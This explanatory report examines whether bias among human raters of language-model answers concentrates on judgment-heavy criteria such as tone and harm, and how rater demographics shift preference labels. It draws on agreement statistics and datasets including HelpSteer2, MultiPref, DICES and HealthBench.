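# Rater subjectivity and bias in human preference data

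## What do raters judge, and how could their judgments carry bias?

Preference data record people's judgments of a language model's output. Usually a rater, who may be paid or a recruited volunteer, reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Sometimes the rater scores each answer instead. Companies train their models to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer, so a bias among the raters can carry over to the model.

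Bias may enter mainly where raters must use their own judgment, on matters such as tone or harm, and much less where they can check a fact. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not neutral and lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue, demographics and interface design among the influences on human judgments. A tired rater and a rater from another culture may both give an unexpected label, but their labels have different consequences for training.

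### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers first fine-tune this model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers that people have written. Demonstrations are expensive, and for a quality like politeness nobody can write down the one correct answer. Most people can still say which of two answers is more polite, so in the next stage raters compare answers to the same prompt.

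Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The label records only that the rater preferred the second answer, so it would be the same whether the rater knew the right name, liked the longer answer, or liked its caution.

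Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. This is often a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the wider the gap between two scores, the more probable the preference. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, but the pairs still come from the same kind of choice.

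Small decisions about how to collect preferences change what the data contain. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* (Lambert, 2026) compares several interfaces. Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no midpoint, so raters with no preference still had to favor one response, while other interfaces allow a tie. Most developers then reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. Raters also follow written instructions, which outsiders usually don't see. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, were among the first that the public could read.

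Raters no longer supply all the feedback. For mathematics, Lambert explains, developers can build preference pairs automatically by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one. A few lines of code can check whether an answer follows an instruction to use only lowercase letters. Models also judge other models' answers, sometimes against a written rubric. But people are still involved. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) and for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) each have a section on crowd workers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists human-generated text alongside synthetic data, although "human-generated text" could include writing but not ratings. These section headings and source lists show that people still do some of the work, but give little information about which judgments they make. Arena's revenue also suggests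 a continuing role for people. The company grew out of a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and its annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, according to Lambert, though it sells evaluation and not training labels.

The kind of work that automation removes may matter more than the amount. Preferences, in Lambert's words, "are what we reach for when there is no right answer". If code is used to check the answers that can be checked, a larger share of the remaining human labels will concern taste, tone and harm.

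### One pair of answers, two raters

Suppose a user's grandmother says she could not vote in Swiss national elections as a young woman, and the user asks whether that can be true. Answer A reads: "Yes, your grandmother is right. Swiss women gained the national vote in 1959." Answer B reads: "She's right, and the Swiss should blush about it. Women had to wait until 1971."

Two raters first judge whether the date is right. They look it up and find that Swiss men rejected the proposal in 1959 and accepted it in 1971, so both mark A wrong and B right. If one had made a mistake, the other could have pointed to the historical record. They then judge whether the tone is respectful. The first rater finds B friendly because it takes the grandmother's side. The second reads it as a sneer at a whole country and prefers A's plain courtesy. They can't settle this disagreement by looking something up.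 If the form asks only which answer is better, the second rater has to weigh a wrong date against an unpleasant joke, and may well choose A while agreeing with the first rater on every checkable fact.

The date is an objective criterion, while the tone depends heavily on judgment. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use a finer scale adopted from earlier work on content analysis. Its first level is manifest content, which anyone can observe on the surface, such as the number of words in a document. The second is latent pattern content, where guidelines can define the task well but some reasonable disagreement will remain, as when people classify an ambiguous image. The third is latent projective content, where raters must draw on their own background and beliefs, for instance to judge whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll would remove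 disagreement about manifest content as noise and keep disagreement about projective content as signal. They concede that subjective tasks also contain plain mistakes. This concession is important because two conflicting labels on tone look the same whether the raters hold different values or one of them was not paying attention.

These are positions along a line, and a criterion can move in either direction. If answer A omitted the word "national", even the date would be arguable. The canton of Vaud gave women the vote in its own affairs in 1959, so a rater from Lausanne could defend A, but Appenzell Innerrhoden held out until 1990. In the other direction, a rule that any joke about a nationality is disrespectful would make the two raters agree about B, but it would replace their own sense of respect. Kraus and Kroll recount a similar cautionary case, in which researchers at UCLA sorted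 television programmes by violence and worked hard for agreement among their coders. They achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

### Kappa and alpha

Any test of where raters disagree needs a measure of agreement, and the plain percentage is a poor one. Two people who answer yes or no by flipping coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters, corrects for this:

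kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. Both said yes to 52 dogs, both said no to 1, and they disagreed on 7, so the observed agreement was 53/60, or 0.883. One examiner had said yes 58 times and the other 53 times. If they had assigned the same numbers of yes and no verdicts at random, they would have agreed with probability (58/60 × 53/60) + (2/60 × 7/60), or 0.858. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or about 0.18.

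Kowalska and colleagues next kept the seven disagreements and spread the agreements evenly between yes and no.

| | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 52 | 1 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Rebalanced data | 27 | 26 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When nearly every label is "yes", chance agreement is high, and a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa sharply. The two kappas are therefore not comparable. The low one still partly reflects real trouble with the unfit dogs, since the examiners' agreement in the real data was 94% on the common verdict and only 22% on the rare one.

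Labels for harm are often lopsided too, since most answers are harmless, and this can make kappa low even when raters usually agree. For example, Kraus and Kroll used two automatic filters for controversial questions that agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions but had a kappa of 0.09. If a study reports a lower kappa for harmfulness than for helpfulness, much of the gap could therefore come from the rarity of harmful answers rather than from greater disagreement about harm.

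Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which suits preference data because each rater usually sees only a fraction of the items. On a graded scale, it can also count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Kraus and Kroll used alpha when they asked 80 people whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, with each person judging ten of fifty questions. Alpha was 0.21, which means people agreed only a little about which questions were subjective. These questions were probably harder than most, though, because Kraus and Kroll had picked ones on which the two filters disagreed.

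### Disagreement, pool skew and systematic bias

Disagreement, pool skew and systematic bias can each occur without the others, though writers on preference data often conflate them. Disagreement means that raters gave different labels to the same item, for whatever reason. Pool skew means that the raters differ in make-up from the population they are meant to represent. Systematic bias is a shift of the labels in one direction that does not average out as more labels are collected.

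Raters can disagree without being biased. If raters are checking dates and each misreads one in ten, at random and independently, two raters will disagree on 18% of the items. Because these errors tend to cancel out, a majority vote of three raters is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five only 0.9%.

A model can do some of this cancelling by itself. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, and trained a neural network on the result. When the mistakes were random, the network matched the true labels better than it matched the corrupted ones, even at very low kappa, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned the overuse, and its measured accuracy came out too high because the test labels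 had the same fault. Where the real relationship in the data was weak, this could happen at a kappa above 0.8, which many computational linguists took as a guarantee of quality. Reidsma and Carletta concluded that researchers should look at the form of the disagreement, because no single agreement figure can separate random mistakes from patterned ones.

Raters can agree perfectly and still be biased. If two raters always pick the more confident answer, and the answers' left-right order is shuffled, their kappa is 1. Adding five hundred raters who choose the same way would leave both the agreement and the bias unchanged.

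Real raters show a weaker version of this. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. Judged against the researchers' own check of 300 examples, which they admit is not strictly unbiased, the crowdworkers missed errors in general and missed more of them in the assertive answers. A newer experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), attached confidence labels to chatbot answers. People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 on average, and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct changed the ratings by about the same amount.

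Raters may dislike doubt more than they like emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that, in the preference data it examined, emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones. Hedging phrases were also more common in rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%), a small but significant difference. In either case, the raters share a bias, and it partly concerns factual accuracy, which is supposed to be the most objective thing they judge.

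Pool skew can reverse the majority label. Suppose 80% of people under forty enjoy the joke in answer B, but only 30% of older people do. In a population where 30% are under forty, 45% enjoy it. In a pool of raters where 70% are under forty, 65% do. Hiring more raters from the same pool would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. The skew would do no harm if both age groups felt the same about the joke. It should also hardly matter who checks the date, provided they look it up.

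Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe these cases with one model, in which a label is the item's true value plus three errors. The errors come from the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies, and passing lapses such as distraction. Collecting more labels averages out the lapses, but adding raters averages out the stable tendencies only if those tendencies point in different directions, which depends on who is in the pool. Neither removes the error when an item misleads every rater.

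Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks in which each rater has their own true label. A label on tone, for example, can be biased only relative to the judgments of a chosen population, because there is no fact to compare it with, as there is for a date. A company that serves users in forty countries and one that serves a single hospital could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same labels are skewed.

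### The claim in three links

The claim that bias enters preference data through judgment-heavy criteria, and passes from there into reward models, depends on three links.

1. Disagreement concentrates on judgment-heavy criteria. Raters split over tone or harm more than they split over dates.
2. The disagreement follows who the raters are. People of different ages, countries or politics split along those lines, so the make-up of the pool moves the labels.
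3. Training carries the shift into the reward model, which then scores answers as that pool would have and not as the wider population would.

The first link could hold without causing bias if the splits over tone were as random as misread dates. The second link would turn a skewed pool of raters into biased labels. The third could fail even if the other two held, for instance if the shift in labels were too small or too irregular for a reward model to learn. Bias can also reach a reward model without the first two links. If raters all favor confident answers too much, their labels can carry that bias into training even when the raters agree with one another and have similar backgrounds.

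## Do raters disagree more on judgment-heavy criteria?

Projects in which the same people scored the same answers on several criteria give better evidence on this question than kappas from different studies. Comparing kappas across studies cannot settle the question, because the raters and items also differ.

### Five scores for one answer

One such project produced HelpSteer2, a dataset that Nvidia released for training reward models. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three raters per answer (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). The paper reports a kappa weighted by the square of the gap between two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

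| Attribute | Kappa at first | After clearer instructions and quality control | After dropping disputed samples | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |

Raters agreed much more about correctness than about the three qualities of style, as the claim predicts. Helpfulness doesn't fit the claim, because raters agreed about it as well as they did about correctness, even though nobody can look up whether an answer is helpful.

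The likely reason is that the two scores were so closely correlated (0.94). Almost all the answers were coherent, so Wang and colleagues suggest that their helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier version of the dataset, which used weaker models. An overall judgment can apparently behave like an objective criterion when it depends mostly on one checkable quality. But raters could have produced the same correlation by forming a general impression first and scoring correctness to match, which would make correctness partly a judgment too. The first-round kappa of 0.472 is low for something that raters could in principle look up.

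The rise from the first column to the third has several causes. The raters' employer clarified the instructions, for instance on whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation. It also removed raters who often disagreed with the others. When three raters' helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more raters scored the answer, and only the three closest sets of scores were kept. Finally, Nvidia dropped the samples whose scores were still more than two points apart, about 10% of the total. The finished dataset excludes roughly half of all the labels.

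Clearer instructions may have produced real agreement, but dropping the dissenters raises kappa automatically, and it did so unevenly. The last filter used only the helpfulness scores, so it raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness but by only 0.01 for verbosity and complexity. Raters agreed more on correctness than on complexity from the start, but the gap doubled over the whole process, from 0.18 to 0.37, so someone who sees only the final figures will overestimate the original difference.

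Filtering can also hide differences in agreement between types of prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical kappas for general prompts (0.896), science and mathematics (0.894), and code (0.897). But the team had again kept only the three closest labels, then removed pairs that still had large disagreements, partly because it considered such tasks "overly subjective". If general prompts had produced more disputes than code, this filtering would have removed many of those disputes.

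The standard deviations in the table matter as much as the kappas, because weighted kappa depends on how spread out the scores are. It is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between two raters to twice the variance of the scores. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, and when scores are this close together, even small gaps lower kappa. The published figures imply that two raters were typically between 0.7 and 1 point apart on each of the five attributes, and about as far apart on correctness as on coherence. The low kappa for coherence therefore means that raters could not reliably tell one coherent answer from another. This is a problem for a reward model that has to learn coherence, but it is not evidence that raters disagreed more about coherence.

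### What raters split over

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed the individual labels behind HelpSteer2, including those that Nvidia had dropped, and behind MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Kappa on the unfiltered preferences was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

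The team then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
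| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual errors, broken output | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement has little to do with morals or politics. When one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53, and raters differed over which response they preferred. Another user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a database program. One model described itself as a server and the other printed a command prompt, and both responses were defensible interpretations of the request.

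Disputes closer to moral judgment, such as whether a model should explain "acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet", appear mainly in MultiPref. Some of its prompts came from an Anthropic collection about harmlessness, whereas HelpSteer2's raters had instructions to flag unsafe content. The amount of moral disagreement in a dataset depends heavily on which prompts its makers chose.

The samples were small. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories using 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then checked the categories by sorting another 50 pairs from each. They agreed on the exact set of causes with a kappa of just under 0.6, so identifying why raters disagreed also takes some judgment.

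A larger problem with using the table to test the claim is that it shows what share of disagreements involve verbosity, while the claim is about how often raters disagree when verbosity is at stake. Two answers nearly always differ in length, but it is probably much rarer for one to contain an error that the other doesn't, so verbosity could top the list simply because it has more chances to cause disagreement. Ruling this out would require knowing how often raters agreed even though the answers differed in length. Errors also account for more of the disagreements than one might expect, playing a part in HelpSteer2 slightly more often than unclear prompts or aesthetic taste did.

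### Grading by rubric

A rubric avoids the problem of unequal opportunities to disagree, because every rater has to answer every item for every text. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two instructors graded each of 55 draft research proposals by computer science students on 36 criteria. Although the proposals are not model output, the task is close to grading a model's answer with a rubric.

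Measured as a plain weighted percentage, agreement was lowest for the criteria about methodology (0.62), motivation (0.76) and approach (0.77). Apart from a catch-all category for bonus and penalty points, it was highest for form (0.97) and the schedule (0.93). This fits the claim that raters disagree more on judgment-heavy criteria, though the scales exaggerate the pattern a little. All seven methodology criteria were scored either 0 or 1, so every mismatch counted in full, while a one-step mismatch on a criterion scored from 0 to 2 counted only a quarter as much.

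The groups rank differently by alpha, with metadata lowest at 0.00. One of the two metadata criteria is whether the required metadata are present. Checking this takes almost no judgment, yet alpha for the criterion was −0.10. The metadata were present in every proposal, and all the disagreement came from one instructor who had misunderstood the check. Instructors also disagreed about whether students had used the template, because a few decided that renamed chapter headings meant they had not.

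The result for methodological detail is more reliable. On that criterion, 47% of the instructors' marks were 1 and 53% were 0, so lopsided labels can't explain a low alpha. The instructors agreed on 49% of the drafts, about the rate expected by chance.

Some of the disagreement in *Exposía* came from the grading instructions rather than the instructors' tastes. Those who graded during the semester were told to resolve doubts in the student's favor, because their scores affected real grades. A second group later regraded the drafts without that instruction and was stricter on most criteria. On whether a proposal covered the key literature, the two groups differed by an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 2.

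### Labels for harm

Raters also agree less on safety labels that require more judgment. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) asked four raters, who between them had experience of several kinds of disability, to assess the same 175 prompts on each criterion. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.86 on which disability a prompt concerned, 0.63 on how harmful it was, and between 0.43 and 0.56 on three aspects of severity.

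Pairs of these raters then marked 525 model answers as harmful or safe, with an average kappa of 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. The result for physical harm fits the claim well, since anyone can see what is wrong with telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check on an egg, but the result for stereotyping does not, because recognizing it takes plenty of judgment. The kappas are also imprecise, since eleven prompts and three models give only 33 answers about pity. The categories with the largest share of disputed answers, at 33%, were denial of human rights and advice about identity, rather than pity or erasure.

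Such results can't test whether raters disagree more on subjective criteria if researchers label a criterion subjective after seeing that people disagreed about it. *SocialPersona* (2026), a benchmark for personalized answers, had three people score 30 responses. It gives an alpha of 0.79 for fluency, which it describes as the most objective of its criteria, 0.71 for concreteness, and 0.65 for coverage, which it describes as the most subjective. Coverage means whether the response engages with the user's particular interests. One could easily argue that coverage is more objective than fluency, since a rater can check it against a list of interests and has no such list for fluency. In HelpSteer2, coherence, the criterion nearest to fluency, started with the lowest kappa of all. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) similarly attributes weak agreement on its style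 items to their subjective nature.

### Other reasons for low agreement

Vague or broad definitions can produce disagreement that has little to do with values. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at Cisco, compared the labels three people gave to 392 items from a safety benchmark. The raters disagreed on about 9 items for hate speech, 17 for harassment and 118 for non-violent crime. Moral weight doesn't explain this pattern, since hate speech would then have been near the top. Non-violent crime covers everything from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, and raters often put such items in a neighboring category instead. The count for hate speech is somewhat low because the benchmark has no category for it, so most items were presumably an easy "no".

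These raters had detailed written definitions, more than 300 lines long for harassment, so length alone did not eliminate disagreement. Three language models given the same definitions disagreed on only about 33 of the items for non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda argue that people cannot keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition.

People sometimes disagree about what a criterion covers but rarely about how to apply it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), coders read explanations of judgments about literary style and marked which criteria each one mentioned. Agreement among human coders was low for voice (kappa of 0.34) and novelty (0.27). When coders agreed that a criterion was mentioned, they nearly always agreed on whether the comment was favorable.

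The choice of items also affects agreement, as it did for coherence in HelpSteer2. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) used the same harm scale for four models' answers, but alpha was 0.82 for GPT-4o's and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's, so something about the answers must have made the difference. In a larger comparison of model releases, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that most disputes were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and raters almost never gave scores from opposite ends of the scale. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for harm, but on prompts chosen because a strong safety classifier had got them wrong. Most people would disagree more about borderline cases, whatever the criterion. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments but had a kappa of −0.01 because the labels were so lopsided.

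Lack of expertise explains some disagreement, but the evidence is mixed. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts agreed with one another more consistently than crowdworkers did, even though empathy seems very subjective. The experts may have learned a common standard, which would make the criterion more like a rule for them. In MultiPref, however, two of the four raters for each pair were experts who had passed a screening, and Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that these two gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs. General expertise doesn't settle matters of preference, such as how long an answer should be.

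An objective criterion can also become a matter of judgment when the rater can't check it. HelpSteer2's raters had no expertise in programming, so Nvidia removed prompts that contained code, but difficult mathematics remained. One of the diverging pairs concerned an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One answer proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, not generators. A rater who doesn't know this has to go by how plausible the answer sounds. Disagreement about correctness may then show only that one rater knew some number theory.

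### A test with the criteria sorted independently

The most direct test comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, in which physicians marked whether model answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. They had three language models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative based on their wording, so that a criterion wouldn't be called subjective just because people disagreed about it.

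Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They disagreed more when a criterion was more normative, a small but statistically significant effect. Based on the published coefficient, a criterion one standard deviation more normative than average would have a disagreement rate of about 26%. However, the three models that classified the criteria were inconsistent, with a kappa of only 0.43, and the share they classified as normative ranged from 71% to 91%. Noise of this kind usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

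Borgohain and Mariathas also report that the criterion being judged explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and they conclude that better rubrics alone will not help much. But a small share can still reflect sizable differences between criteria. Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, who either agreed or didn't, and no model can predict most of the variation in such yes-or-no outcomes. Their estimate of 3.9% for this yes-or-no measure implies that disagreement rates differ between criteria with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so physicians could disagree twice as often on some criteria as on others. It is much less clear that normative wording explains these differences, since its correlation with disagreement across the 34 criteria was a modest 0.31.

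Missing information had a stronger effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, and on 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the uncertainty was purely medical, so that more context would not have settled it, they disagreed on only 13.4%, perhaps because they agreed that a good response should admit the uncertainty. The higher disagreement on unclear prompts fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that about a fifth of diverging pairs involved a prompt with more than one valid reading. It suggests that some disagreement would disappear if raters knew what the user wanted.

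Raters therefore tend to disagree more on judgment-heavy criteria, but not always. They often disagree about length, format and other matters of style, and several projects found less agreement on questions that require more judgment. However, it has not been established that the need for judgment is the main cause. Raters have agreed closely on helpfulness and sometimes on harm, but poorly on the more factual question of whether a student supplied metadata. A decisive test would classify the criteria in advance by how much judgment they need, use answers that vary equally on each criterion, choose raters able to check the facts, and keep every disputed label. None of these projects did all four.

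## How much of the disagreement follows who the raters are?

A skewed pool of raters shifts the labels only if the groups in it judge differently, as the two age groups did over the joke about the Swiss. So the claim's second link holds only if raters' characteristics predict their labels. The size of the differences also matters, because a large enough study can detect a gap too small to have any practical effect.

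### Many raters on the same conversations

Most datasets have three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used many more, on two samples drawn from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In DICES-990, each of 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. In DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers wanted equal numbers of these raters in twelve groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. They later removed 19 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

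Everyone in DICES-350 judged the same conversations, so a gap between groups can't come from one group seeing worse conversations. Raters answered detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall rating "unsafe". About 60% of the resulting ratings were "safe" and 33% were "unsafe".

Aroyo and colleagues compared how closely raters agreed within each racial or ethnic group. Latine raters agreed most by one measure and White raters by two others. White raters could agree closely with one another and still give the same average rating as everyone else, so these measures don't show whether the groups' ratings differ. The team also modelled the effect of demographics and concluded that some characteristics influence safety judgments more than others. According to *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), the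 DICES researcher Christopher Homan and colleagues later studied combinations of characteristics and found differences especially for race and gender.

Occupation made a large difference in DICES-350. Google's safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes would not lean so heavily in one direction. A company that replaced its crowd of raters with experts like these would get much stricter labels, whatever the experts' age or ethnicity.

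DICES-350 contains 36,400 usable ratings from only 104 people. For comparing groups, the number of people matters more than the number of ratings. If the 22 Latine raters rated another thousand conversations, the extra ratings would show more precisely how those 22 people rate, but would reveal little more about Latine raters in general.

### Gaps that depend on the question

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited far more people and asked less of each. Their 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts were about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to respond as a Republican voter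 or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

Raters disagreed on between 84.5% (for sensitivity) and 86.2% (for helpfulness) of the answers. These rates are less striking than they look, because any difference on the five-point scale counted as disagreement and the average answer had about three raters. Suppose three raters hold the same view of an answer, but each gives it the same middling score only half the time and otherwise scores it one point higher or lower, equally often. At least one of their scores would differ from the others on 84% of answers. Since small variations in scoring can produce rates this high, we can't learn much from them about which criteria divide people.

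Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of each rater characteristic while holding the others constant, and seven effects were statistically significant.

| Criterion | Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men | Women | 0.82 |
| Stereotypical bias | Men | Women | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity | Black raters | White raters | 1.58 |
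| Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.27 |
| Emotional awareness | Black raters | White raters | 1.44 |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 0.59 |

The paper describes these figures as percentages: men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black raters gave 44% higher ratings for emotional awareness than White raters. In fact they are changes in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 30% chance corresponds to odds of 0.43. Suppose 30% of women agree that an answer is toxic. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.82 gives odds of 0.35 for comparable men, which is a probability of 26%. The gap is four percentage points. Similarly, if 40% of White raters find an answer emotionally aware, the odds ratio of 1.44 implies that about 49% of comparable Black raters do. That gap of nine points is large enough to notice,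 but it is a long way from scores that are 44% higher. (The abstract also gives 27.9% as conservatives' difference on emotional awareness. That figure belongs to sensitivity, and the one for emotional awareness is 27.1%.)

Gender mattered for toxicity and stereotypes, politics and ethnicity for sensitivity and emotional awareness, and age for helpfulness. Living in Germany rather than the United States had no significant effect on any criterion. The survey estimated 70 effects, so three or four would have passed the usual 5% test by chance even if no groups differed. Seven passed, but only three of those would still be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, so the other four are less certain. The three are the effects for men on stereotypes, Black raters on sensitivity, and raters in their fifties on helpfulness.

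Some gaps may also be specific to these answers. Conservatives may have found the answers more sensitive partly because the model wrote some of them in the voice of a Republican voter. If so, the gap could shrink or reverse with other material.

Most of the disagreement remained within groups. Ali and colleagues found that agreement on toxicity, measured by alpha, was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.33 among conservatives and 0.44 among Black raters. If gender or politics caused most of the disagreement, raters who shared them would agree much more closely.

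### Statistically significant and small

Researchers can be confident that a trait affects ratings even when it explains very little about them. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 raters in the United States score the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. They used a language model to write each of several thousand requests at eleven levels of harm, then chose mostly prompts from the middle of the range, where people were likely to disagree. They also collected ten demographic details about each rater and condensed the results of psychological tests, including tests of values, moral attitudes and empathy, into three scores.

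Ten of these thirteen traits had a significant effect. Raters who had experienced more toxicity online or who used social media more saw more harm, while more educated, male and liberal raters saw less. Together, the traits explained only 2.3% of the ratings' variance (the average squared distance of a rating from the overall mean). Adding combinations of traits, such as education and political affiliation, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3%.

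Li and colleagues reply that the design limits what traits can explain. A rater's education is the same for all 150 prompts, so by itself it can only help explain differences between raters' average scores, not differences between prompts. The team had deliberately chosen prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. If, for example, differences between raters' averages made up 20% of the total variance, traits could explain at most that 20%, and 2.3% would be about a ninth of the maximum. This point is sound, because more uniform prompts would have given the traits a larger share. The contrast between 2.3% and 27.3% therefore doesn't measure how much rater traits matter in general.

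But having so few raters can also make their traits seem to explain more than they do. Among 100 people, ten traits assigned at random would account for about 10% of the differences between the raters' averages, or 2% of the total variance in the same example. The larger model had 24 predictors, which would explain nearly 5% of the total variance if they were random. Both figures are close to the observed ones.

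A related weakness is that the significance tests make it too easy for a trait to appear significant. The model of rater traits accounted for some prompts being more harmful than others, but not for some raters being stricter than others for reasons unrelated to those traits. It therefore treated 150 ratings from one strict graduate as 150 separate pieces of evidence about graduates.

Li and colleagues also found that some traits changed how much weight raters gave to particular features. Race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each affected how much a risk to children raised the score. These effects were also small, but they bear more directly on disagreement because they could lead two equally strict raters to score the same prompt differently.

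### Culture and demographics

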